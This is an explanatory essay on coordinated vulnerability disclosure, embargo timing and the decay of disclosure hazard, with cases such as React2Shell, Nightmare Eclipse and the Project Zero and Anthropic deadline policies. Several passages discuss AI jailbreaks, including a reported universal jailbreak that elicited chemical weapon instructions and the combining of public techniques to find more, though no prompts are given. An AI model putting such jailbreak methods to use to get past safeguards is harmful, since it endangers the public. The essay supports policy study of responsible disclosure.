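# Coordinated disclosure, embargoes and how quickly disclosure hazard decays

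## What disclosure hazard is, and how it ends

Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a weakness in software that lets someone break its security. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw. Developers cannot repair a flaw they have not heard of, so whoever finds one has good reason to disclose it, but attackers also read what is published. The conventions for informing developers and users without helping attackers go back about 30 years, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), which proposes extending them to AI models. Researchers who find a way past a model's safeguards, or show that a model can do something dangerous, must now also decide whom to tell, what to hold back and for how long.

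### One flaw and its dates

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps finders and software makers deal with each other. Its *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the parties involved. The finder identifies the flaw, and the reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, which is usually the developer. A deployer, such as a company's IT department or a user with a laptop, installs the fix. A coordinator helps organise the response, for instance when a developer does not answer. The list does not include attackers, though every choice the other parties make depends on what attackers know.

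In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately and publishes later, on agreed or announced terms. The embargo is the period when those who know about the finding keep it from the public. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists discovery, reporting, validation, repair and public announcement, followed by deployment, when the repair reaches the machines that need it.

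A flaw in React, a software library that many websites run on, went through most of this in a few days. It let a stranger run code on a website's server. According to React's (2025) timeline, Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November 2025, and Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day. By 1 December engineers had a fix and were testing it with hosting companies, some of which put temporary protections in place. On 3 December, after a four-day embargo, React released the fix together with a public notice that rated the flaw's severity 10.0, the highest on the standard scale.

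The attackers needed less time than that. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* records scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the notice, and Amazon observed the same, according to CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims*. But in the following week, the security company Wiz still found half of the exposed systems without the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also moved its deadline for federal agencies forward from 26 December to 12 December. The time between when a fix is released and when users install it is called the patch gap.

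The React timeline begins with the report, so it doesn't show when Davidson found the flaw or whether somebody else had found it before him. Such gaps are normal. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched open records for 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks. They could date publication for 98% of the flaws, a fix for 15.7%, discovery for 9.6% and the report to the developer for none. Most of their attack dates mark the day a catalogue listed the flaw, not the day of the first attack. Average intervals between any two of these events are therefore based on sparse records.

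The order of events can also differ. In the sample of *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), 77.56% of flaws became public after the developer's fix, on average 16.63 days later. In seven cases the developer announced the flaw first and released a fix 39.96 days later on average. Attackers may also exploit a flaw before the developer knows about it, which is called a zero-day attack. A 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, summarised by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average.

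### What a finder can reveal

"Disclosure" covers at least three different acts: revealing that a flaw exists, explaining how it works, and handing out a working tool.

Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, now routinely does the mildest of these. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team names the developer and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw. It also gives the date of the report and the disclosure deadline, which is the date it will publish details. For example, one entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a report about macOS Frameworks that Apple received on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Google Project Zero argues that this doesn't materially help attackers, since all sufficiently complex software contains flaws. That argument is persuasive for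 an operating system but less so for a small program with one function, where the name alone narrows the search. A finder who wants to reveal even less can publish a hash commitment, a fingerprint of a secret document that can later be used to prove the document existed unchanged on the date the fingerprint was published.

An explanation of the mechanism is far more useful to an attacker. React withheld it on 3 December and promised to publish it after the rollout. Davidson (2025) also withheld it in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, to give people time to patch. But they could not withhold the fix, and Google Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure, because a skilled reader can work out from the repair what was broken. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, built a working exploit from some React patches in 30 minutes with a language model's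 help, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. This is one man's account of his own test, but if it is typical, withholding the mechanism protects users for very little time once the fix is out.

Once a working tool is public, attackers no longer need the skill to build one. According to Davidson, a genuine public exploit for the React flaw began to circulate about 30 hours after the notice, and he released his own several hours later. He had already warned of supposed exploits that did not use the real flaw, so some of the earliest attack attempts probably could not have succeeded. Researchers also publish proofs of concept, code that demonstrates a flaw but is not a finished attack tool. Google Project Zero says its own nearly always need substantial further work, because a real attack usually combines several flaws and the team typically publishes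 code for only one. The React flaw was enough by itself, which is why a working tool followed the explanation so quickly.

### The AI counterparts

A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes an AI model give help its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. Jailbreaks resemble exploits, except that fully explaining one is nearly the same as supplying the tool. If the jailbreak is a piece of text, anyone who can read it can use it. The finder can still announce that a jailbreak exists, or describe it in general terms.

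*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, a definition that would include jailbreaks. Some flaws affect many developers' models at once, but recipients do not pass reports on by default. The finder therefore has to write to each developer separately, and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. The paper also uses "hazard" in the safety engineer's sense of conditions that may lead to an incident, which exist whether or not anyone publishes. Disclosure hazard, by contrast, measures the effect of publishing.

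A capability finding is a result showing that an AI system can do something dangerous, with or without the method used to elicit it. For example, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) states in one sentence that the company's systems had already uncovered zero-day flaws in other people's software, but gives no method. Even so, such a statement can be more informative than a statement that some product has a flaw, because everybody already assumes that large programs have flaws. Before a capability appears, nobody can be sure that trying for it is worth the money, and the announcement removes that doubt.

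Publishing the method of a safety evaluation raises a separate problem. To learn what a model can do at its best, evaluators write tasks, supply tools and adjust their instructions until performance stops improving. Other researchers need a description of this process to check the result, but the same description may show a malicious user how to get the dangerous performance. If the tasks themselves become public, developers may also train on them, deliberately or not, and make the test unreliable for later models. An evaluator can therefore publish the score and withhold the method, but readers must then take the score on trust.

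### A difference between two futures

Disclosure hazard is the extra harm to expect from publishing a finding now, compared with leaving it unpublished:

disclosure hazard = expected harm if published now − expected harm if left unpublished

It is easy to forget that a flaw usually causes some harm even if it isn't published. Suppose ten criminal groups would each use a certain flaw to do one unit of damage a week if they had it, and users will have installed a fix in four weeks. If none of the groups has the flaw or would find it in that time, there is no damage without publication and 10 × 4 = 40 units with it, so the hazard is 40. If nine of the groups already have it, there are 36 units of damage without publication and 40 with it, so the hazard is only 4. Without publication, users are much worse off in the second case, but publication would add little to the damage.

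Publication may also hurry people along. If it cuts the four weeks to three, publishing costs 30 units in either case. The hazard is then 30 where nobody held the flaw, and minus 6 where nine groups did: silence has become the more dangerous choice. In symbols, with *N* groups each doing harm *h* per week, a share *s* of them already holding the flaw, and users exposed for *P* weeks after publication or *U* weeks under silence:

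hazard = *N* × *h* × (*P* − *s* × *U*)

The hazard turns negative once *s* exceeds *P*/*U*, here three quarters.

Two well-known arguments in computer security are claims about the terms of this sum. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010) reports the case for immediate publication, which is that attackers may already be using a given flaw, and that publicity lets users protect themselves and presses the developer for a fast fix. In other words, *s* may be high, and *P* is shorter than *U*. Google Project Zero argues that its few publications of unrepaired flaws have a neutral short-term effect, because an attacker who can turn one of its reports into a reliable attack could usually have built a similar attack without it.

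The toy example's main weakness is that it treats all attackers alike. In the 2012 study, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure, so the early holders had evidently attacked few machines. Some of the flaws would have spread anyway, so disclosure may not account for the whole increase. Still, publishing a flaw can do harm even when some attackers already have it. For example, a spy agency with a dozen targets may hold a flaw for a year before publication makes it available to every gang that scans the whole internet.

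### Repair, overtaking and defence

Disclosure hazard changes from day to day. When it falls at a steady rate, we can measure its decline by a hazard half-life, the time it takes to halve, but it often falls abruptly. Three things can end it.

The hazard can end when the flaw is repaired. For software, this means that users have installed the fix, so the hazard outlasts the developer's work by the length of the patch gap. Attackers can begin to learn from the fix once it is public. Project Zero now assumes no delay between patch and attack, as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). On that assumption, publishing an explanation of the flaw soon after the fix gives attackers little extra help, even while many machines remain vulnerable.

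Disclosure hazard can also end because others already have the information, often through rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by someone else. This does not mean that users are safe. The Decoder reports that Hyunwoo Kim, who had found a Linux flaw, negotiated a five-day embargo with the distributors. Within hours, third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Kim's silence could then do little to protect users, who were in more danger than before. Anthropic, an AI developer, assumed that rediscovery was unlikely until November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

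Defences can also make the information useless while the flaw is still there. Cloudflare wrote network rules that blocked React attacks before they reached its customers' servers, and counted 582 million hits on those rules in about nine days, including scans by security companies. Davidson noted that protections at some hosting companies kept many customers safe even though they were running vulnerable versions. A count of unpatched machines, such as Wiz's figure of half, may therefore overstate how many an attacker could enter. Cloudflare warned that such rules do not replace the fix.

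All three routes apply to software flaws. They also apply to jailbreaks if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can change the model or its filters for everyone at once, with no patch gap. But a jailbreak seldom comes from one faulty line of code, so a change that blocks the reported wording may leave a close variant working. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer can neither withdraw the model nor repair the copies, and releasing a better model does not remove the old files. That leaves overtaking or defences outside the model.

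Capability findings have no repair in the ordinary sense, because nothing is broken. The same skill finds flaws for attackers and for software makers. An AI developer can restrict access to its own model, but people will still know that such a system is possible. The hazard ends mostly by overtaking, when the capability appears in models that many people can use. The time between its first appearance in one model and that point is the diffusion lag. Defence can end the hazard sooner if, for example, software makers use the same capability to fix their own flaws first. Some biological knowledge is the hardest case. The human body can't be patched like software, so a method for making a disease more dangerous keeps working until there is a vaccine or treatment, or until suppliers can reliably refuse the materials. That can take years, and publication cannot be undone in the meantime.

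### Four positions

Supporters of full disclosure would give all details to everybody at once. Supporters of a fixed deadline tell the developer first and publish on a set date, currently after 90 days at Project Zero, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. Others keep the flaw secret until it is fixed, however long that takes. OpenAI comes close to this, with timelines that are "open-ended by default", though it reserves the right to publish. Supporters of withholding would keep back a dangerous capability finding, its method or the model itself, either permanently or for a limited time, as in staged release to gradually more users.

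Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do deadlines bring fixes sooner, or do developers just move the reports with deadlines to the front of the queue? How long does a flaw stay secret if its finder keeps quiet? How much does publication add to what attackers can already do, and which attackers does it help? For AI findings, how long is the diffusion lag, and will anyone use that time to build a defence? Someone who thinks that rediscovery is quick and developers are slow will want to publish early. Someone who thinks that flaws stay secret for a long time and that a public exploit brings in thousands of new attackers will be more inclined to wait. To favour withholding a finding permanently, they must also believe that neither a repair nor a defence will ever arrive.

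## The case for publishing at once

In the early years of computer networks, people who found flaws usually told the developer privately and waited. CERT, now CERT/CC, opened in 1988 as a clearing house for such reports and published a flaw only once a fix was available. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalled in *Full Disclosure* (2001) that this gave developers no reason to hurry. Some developers threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws stayed unrepaired for years.

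Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 to publish flaws whether or not the developer had responded. Its later moderator, known as Aleph One, announced the ten-thousandth subscriber in *Administratrivia* (1997), and by February 2000 the list had more than 40,000. Developers, users and attackers on the list all learned of a flaw at the same time. Some members came to find Bugtraq too cautious, and in July 2002 they announced a rival list called Full Disclosure, which *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002) advertised as unmoderated.

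Supporters of these lists argued that attackers may already know about a flaw, that users need a warning, and that publicity makes developers work faster. Evans, Grosse and colleagues later reported the same arguments.

### Culp and Schneier

Scott Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) attacked publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws without regard for how others might use them. Five worms, or self-spreading programs, had done billions of dollars of damage in the previous year. Each exploited a flaw for which somebody had published instructions, and some reused the published code down to the file names.

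Culp also denied that the instructions helped anyone defend themselves. He wrote that an administrator can install a fix without knowing how the flaw works, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He argued that publicity hadn't made users act either, since developers had released fixes as much as a year before the worms and few people had installed them. He wanted researchers to report flaws privately and, once a fix was ready, to publish which products were affected, what damage the flaw could do and how to protect against it. Large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001).

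Schneier replied the next month with a picture he called the Window of Exposure. Imagine a graph of the danger from one flaw over time. Danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes an automatic tool, and falls as users install the fix, though never quite to zero. What matters is the area under the curve:

exposure = ∫ danger(*t*) d*t*

Publication is meant to shorten the period of danger, whereas secrecy is meant to keep the danger low while it lasts. Total exposure depends on both, so a danger level of 1 for 100 weeks adds up to the same exposure as a level of 10 for ten weeks.

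Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier answered that there actually was a fire, and he thought experience had shown that short embargoes were better. When researchers published only vague warnings, developers denied the flaw, and when they published the science without code, developers called it theoretical. Working demonstration code settled the dispute and let outsiders check that the fix worked. As a contrasting case, he cited Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's video encryption but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the break as theoretical, and buyers had to trust either Ferguson or Intel.

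The worms Culp cited are good evidence that attackers reuse published code. They are weaker evidence against publishing before a fix, because fixes already existed in his examples. Schneier relied on what he had seen of the industry over about eight years, and developers may also have become faster at fixing flaws because their customers were losing more money to attacks. The two men disagreed less than they seemed to. Although Schneier was a well-known defender of full disclosure, he wanted researchers to give developers a few weeks' notice, opposed distributing easy-to-use attack tools, and would not have published a flaw in something like air traffic control that nobody could easily fix.

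Schneier gave the economic reasoning in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). A flaw harms users far more than it harms the developer, so the developer treats it as a public relations problem, and publication makes that problem worse. He argued that private notice works only while the developer faces the threat of full disclosure. If he is right, the few finders who publish at once help all those who report privately.

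### When disclosure helps security

Peter Swire, a legal scholar who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to work out when each side is right. Swire (2004) presented the result to the Full Disclosure list in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*. He started from two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere, the computer experts' "there is no security through obscurity" and the soldiers' "loose lips sink ships." His model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, has four cases, based on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

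| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: everybody already has the information | Open source: experts review a design and improve it |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the enemy learns where the ships are | Information sharing: a warning reaches many potential victims, and also the attackers |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden trap may catch an army once, but secrecy protects popular software less well because anyone can buy a copy and probe it a thousand times with little effort, so attackers eventually learn what was hidden. Disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when nobody can order them to act.

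Using the model requires estimating what attackers would learn, and the Shostack + Friends Blog objected that this is harder than Swire allowed. A defender who guesses that attackers will need weeks to work something out may be badly wrong. Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, told Swire that people notice when a physical thing, such as a chair, is stolen but may not notice when their computer is hacked. If so, a lack of reported attacks is poor evidence that a flaw is still secret.

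If Lachlan Davidson had published the React flaw on the day he reported it, he would have helped attackers a great deal, judging by how quickly they responded to the real notice. He would also have helped defenders, who ran websites all over the world and had no common authority. This is Swire's information-sharing case, in which disclosure greatly helps both sides and the best choice depends on the details. Here a short wait was better because engineers had a fix within two days and React could privately reach hosting companies that protected many sites at once. If Meta had ignored the report, the wait could have lasted months and the case for publishing would have been much stronger.

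In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper sent the AI developer SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), he got only an automated reply. Publishing the jailbreak would give attackers a finished tool and do little for most defenders. Only the developer can repair a model on its own servers, and a private message is enough to inform the developer, provided someone reads it. This is close to the military case. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warns that disclosure often favours defence in software but that AI researchers cannot assume the same of their own work.

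The unanswered e-mail weakens the case for silence, but it doesn't make the text safe to publish. Barton-Cooper could announce that the jailbreak exists and that the developer has not responded, though Schneier would expect the developer to ignore the announcement. Attackers can also probe a model repeatedly, as they can a program. One of the two authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A determined attacker might therefore gain little from one more, but publishing it would still save everyone else the work of finding one.

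### Safety claims that nobody can check

Ferguson's silence left buyers in the same position as people who read AI developers' safety claims today. Outsiders cannot check a developer's claim to have blocked a jailbreak unless they know how the jailbreak works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have reason to grade them low. Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and similar weapons bars participants from revealing even resolved ones without consent. Some researchers post their jailbreaks on X, partly because many developers offer no usable private channel for reporting them.

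Barton-Cooper and Gleave share the complaint but reject immediate publication for powerful jailbreaks. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Posting the exact text also does little to show whether the developer has fixed the underlying flaw, because the developer can block that wording the same day. An outsider who then tries it will learn only that this wording fails. A proper check requires the method for producing new variants, which is more dangerous to publish. Researchers could give the method privately to an independent tester, but the public would then have to trust the tester.

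### Nightmare Eclipse

On 3 April 2026 someone calling himself Nightmare Eclipse posted a working exploit for a flaw in Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. By 17 May he had published exploits for six flaws in Microsoft products without first giving the company the details. He alleged that Microsoft had deleted his account for reporting flaws, withheld payments and removed his name from an advisory. The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases 'never justifiable' as researcher threatens to drop more* reported these allegations and noted that nobody had verified them.

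Many people took him for an independent researcher, but in September he identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of the same response centre that Culp once managed. Microsoft had dismissed him in 2025, and he admitted that he had lied about the company suing him, as the Russian magazine Хакер reported in *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026). That makes him a poor witness to how Microsoft treats outsiders, but The Record lists similar complaints from established security companies. One is Tenable, whose chief executive said in 2023 that Microsoft had left a flaw in its cloud service unpatched for months. Schneier wrote in 2001 that a publicist's motives deserve attention, but that selfish motives do not make the information bad.

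The security company Huntress saw attackers use the first three exploits in one company's network between 10 and 16 April, apparently without success, according to Contropiano's *Il fragile patto di fiducia della cybersecurity* (2026). Microsoft's advisories also record attacks with each. Microsoft fixed the first flaw in its April update, but the three flaws from May had no fix and no confirmed attacks by the end of that month.

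Other researchers may have known about some of the flaws before publication. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* reported that Microsoft credited the first flaw to two other researchers. Google Project Zero had identified the problem behind another in 2020, but the fix never reached Windows 11, according to an analysis cited in Clubic's *Microsoft tente-t-il de faire taire un chercheur ?* (2026). If that is correct, it is the best argument for publicity in this affair, since six years of ordinary handling had not removed the flaw. But these earlier finders were researchers, and the first attacks that Huntress saw came a week after publication. The simplest reading is that Naceri's disclosure enabled the attacks, although quiet earlier attacks would be easy to miss.

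On 27 May Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) called such releases "never justifiable" and said the company's Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and those who enable them. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, answered that keeping a flaw from everyone is far worse than publishing it, and that threats from developers push researchers towards silence. On 1 June the company said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people who publish security research, according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*.

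In September Naceri released more exploits, for CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast products (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*), and in November he released another for Windows. By then, according to Punto Informatico's *SignDrop*, nearly all the flaws he had disclosed had been fixed and Microsoft had taken no legal action. It is impossible to tell from this case alone whether the fixes came sooner than they would have after private reports.

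### People who cannot protect themselves

The main objection to publishing at once is that it exposes people who can do nothing until there is a fix. This objection has some empirical support. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

Supporters of full disclosure reply that companies can protect themselves without a fix by switching off the faulty feature, disconnecting a machine or blocking suspicious traffic. Culp conceded that such workarounds sometimes exist, but he thought a fix was the only protection in the vast majority of cases. His aspirin comparison also leaves out the people who develop protections. Anyone who writes a rule to block an attack, as Cloudflare did for React, has to know what the attack looks like. A security commentator quoted in CPO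 Magazine advised companies to deploy workarounds and detection rules as soon as a flaw becomes public, without waiting for the developer.

That advice suits a company with a security team, but a family with one laptop will probably not read the notice. If the flaw is in the family's antivirus program, switching it off creates a new danger. Developers can sometimes help such users before a full fix is ready. Microsoft said in November that Defender was already blocking attempts to use Naceri's latest flaw. But Microsoft could have added the same protection after a private report.

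In the earlier example of ten criminal groups, the reply can be right on average and still leave some people worse off. Suppose five of the groups already know about the flaw, and publication cuts the wait for a fix from four weeks to three. Half the users can switch the feature off as soon as they hear about the flaw, and the other half can do nothing.

| Units of damage | Users who can act | Users who cannot | Total |
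|---|---|---|---|
| Silence: five groups, four weeks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Publication: ten groups, three weeks | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Publication reduces total damage by a quarter, but users who cannot act suffer 50% more harm. That harm would increase further if attackers redirected their spare effort toward those users. Someone who cares only about total damage should publish, but someone who thinks a finder may not put users who cannot act at greater risk to protect those who can should wait, or first look for a workaround that everybody can use.

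Nearly everyone threatened by a dangerous jailbreak is unable to act on a warning about it. The victims of a weapon made with the model's help may never have used the model, and they have no feature to switch off. The developer or a government can switch off the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. A shutdown protects people only while the model runs on the developer's servers, and it also takes the model away from legitimate users.

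## The case for a fixed deadline

A fixed deadline is meant to help people who cannot protect themselves, without making them wait indefinitely for a slow developer. The developer gets time to write and test a fix while most attackers don't know about the flaw, but cannot move the publication date and so gains little by denying the flaw or stalling.

A fixed deadline only works if the finder keeps to it. Outsiders can't see the developer's progress, so a claim that the fix is nearly ready is hard to dispute. When the date arrives, waiting another week will often seem better for users than publishing. But if the finder gives way each time, developers learn not to take deadlines seriously. Supporters of fixed deadlines therefore accept harm in a few cases to keep the threat of publication credible in the others.

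In the earlier example, each of ten criminal groups does one unit of damage a week with the flaw. If two of them already have it, and a developer under no pressure takes 30 weeks to fix it, keeping the flaw secret until then results in 60 units of damage. A deadline of 13 weeks, or about 90 days, cuts this to 26 if the developer finishes just in time. If the developer still takes 30 weeks, the flaw is published at the deadline, all ten groups can attack for the last 17 weeks, and the damage comes to 196.

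Keep *N*, *s* and *U* from the earlier formula, and let *D* be the deadline in weeks and *p* the chance that the developer misses it and takes the full *U* weeks:

expected damage = *N* × [*s* × *D* + *p* × (*U* − *D*)]

This is less than the damage under silence, *N* × *s* × *U*, whenever *p* is smaller than *s*. Here, the deadline helps as long as fewer than one developer in five misses it. Developers fixed 97.7% of Project Zero's reports within 90 days, according to 9to5Google's *Google’s Project Zero trialing full 90 days before disclosing vulnerabilities* (2020), though some might have been as quick without a deadline.

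### Where the numbers came from

CERT/CC gives developers 45 days. Google's security engineers proposed 60 days for critical flaws in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* in 2010, and Project Zero has used 90 since 2014. These deadlines look like judgements about how long a competent developer needs, not how long a flaw stays secret. Ninety days was demanding in 2014, when, according to 9to5Google, developers were taking six months or more to fix some flaws.

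Willis (2021) later explained that Project Zero stayed at 90 days because it preferred to start with a limit most developers could meet and then lower it. He thought the limit would probably be 84 days in 2022, because a multiple of seven makes weekend deadlines rarer. A report sent on a Tuesday, for example, falls due on a Tuesday. That change never came, and 90 days became a convention, which Anthropic also used. In November 2026, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) justified the old figure in terms of attackers, explaining that 90 days made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months.

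### Project Zero's successive rules

Before 2020, Project Zero published details of a flaw after 90 days or when the developer fixed it, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. In 2015, after discussions with developers, it added a 14-day grace period, according to Willis (2020). A developer that fixed a flaw quickly could bring publication forward, leaving its users little time to install the fix. Willis also complained that developers too often made superficial fixes instead of repairing the cause of a reported flaw, as quoted in Info-Tech Research Group's *Project Zero Extends Its Vulnerability Disclosure Agreement to 90 Days*.

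The rule for 2020, called "Full 90", set publication on day 90 whether the developer finished the fix on day 20 or day 90. The team hoped developers would release fixes earlier to give their users more time, and would use the longer period for thorough repairs. But Willis saw no significant change in how long fixes took. Developers also kept complaining that details came out before most users had installed the fix.

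"90+30" followed in 2021 and separated the two periods. If a developer released a fix within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix. If not, it published them on day 90. A developer that expected to finish by day 104 could ask for the grace period, which moved publication to day 120, according to Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. The change made the time for installation explicit but weakened the incentive to release a fix quickly. A fix on day 20 gave users 70 days to install it before publication under Full 90, but only 30 under 90+30, the same as a fix on day 83.

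The table shows the day Project Zero would publish details under each rule, counted from the report and excluding grace periods and special agreements.

| Developer releases a fix on | Before 2020 | Full 90 | 90+30 | Full 30 (from 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 20 | Day 90 | Day 50 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 83 | Day 90 | Day 113 | Day 30 |
| No fix | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 |

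In July 2025 the team kept those dates but added its early notices that a report exists. Willis wanted to shorten what he called the upstream patch gap. For example, a chip maker may have a fix ready, but the company that builds phones around the chip has not yet put it into an update. Without an early notice, the phone maker may not even know there is something to ask for. Willis conceded that the notice would bring unwelcome attention to developers with no such companies depending on them, but those developers accounted for a minority of the team's reports.

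### The move to 30 days

Project Zero replaced 90+30 on 13 November 2026 with a rule it calls "Full X", under which it publishes X days after the report, whether or not the bug is fixed. X starts at 90, then drops to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. While X is 90, the rule is nearly the same as the 2020 one, but without the grace period.

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) gave reasons for a fixed deadline, all involving language models. Attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and several parties are more likely to find the same one. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each. Under the old rules, it often wrote to a developer several times just to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed, which is hard to settle when the code runs only on the developer's servers. Project Zero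 will still report whether there is a fix, but a fix will not change the disclosure date.

Developers whom Project Zero consulted raised three objections to shortening the deadline immediately. Attackers would get details of unrepaired flaws while developers were still learning to work faster. Developers might also fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones that had no deadline, and those who could not meet the new deadline might stop trying. In response, Project Zero chose to shorten the deadline in stages.

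The last of these objections is fundamental because the bargain depends on motivating the developer, and a deadline can't do that if the developer has no hope of meeting it. In the formula, a shorter deadline reduces *D* but may raise *p*. Suppose 5% of developers miss a 13-week deadline and 15% miss a four-week one.

| Share of groups already holding the flaw | Damage with a 13-week deadline | Damage with a four-week deadline |
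|---|---|---|
| Two in ten | 34.5 | 47 |
| Four in ten | 60.5 | 55 |

So if language models have made rediscovery much more common, as Silvanovich believes, a shorter deadline can be right even though more developers miss it. The example uses invented percentages, but it shows which two quantities someone would have to measure to settle the matter. It also assumes that developers who miss the deadline work no faster after publication. If publicity does speed them up, shorter deadlines look better.

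A fixed deadline is harder to justify for volunteers, who may be short of time rather than stalling. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software project maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed all but one of the flaws the team reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, and the other in 31. This is encouraging, but it covers only one team's reports, and a project may still struggle when several finders set it 30-day deadlines at once.

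### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws that its Claude models find and that it reports from 1 January 2027. The deadline will be 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, down from 90 for both. The company has kept much of the discretion that Project Zero gave up. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets it grant extra time to a developer that is making progress and adjust a deadline when a repair is exceptionally complex.

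| | Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high severity; 45 for the rest |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days, under Google's general policy | 7 days |
| Full details after a timely fix | 30 days after the fix | On the deadline | Normally 30 days after the fix |
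| Extra time on request | 14 days, or 3 if attackers are using the flaw | None | 14 days, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw |
| Other exceptions | Earlier publication by agreement | Earlier if the developer asks or others have published; rare extensions, mainly for hardware | Separate timeline for critical infrastructure and changes to internet standards |

If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator without pausing the deadline. It also tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch of reports, and includes a suggested fix where it can. These measures address Hutchins's worry more directly than a longer deadline would, since a volunteer who receives a good draft fix has less work to do.

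The policy does not cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for checking open-source code. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not state which deadline applies to those findings.

### Should severity set the date?

Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm attackers can do with a flaw, but not how likely they are to find it.

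The formula supports her up to a point. If each group does ten units of damage a week instead of one, damage rises tenfold both under silence and with a deadline, so whichever policy was better for the mild flaw is also better for the severe one. This would change if attackers searched harder for severe flaws, because *s* would then rise with severity. Attackers can't know how bad a flaw is before finding it, but they can choose to search the parts of a program where a flaw would be worth most.

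Severity also matters when a developer cannot fix everything at once. For example, two flaws might each take 30 days to repair, with the severe one doing ten units of damage a day until fixed and the mild one doing one. Fixing the severe flaw first leads to 360 units of damage (10 × 30 + 1 × 60), while starting with the mild one leads to 630. A 60-day deadline for both flaws allows either order, but a 30-day deadline for the severe flaw requires the developer to fix it first.

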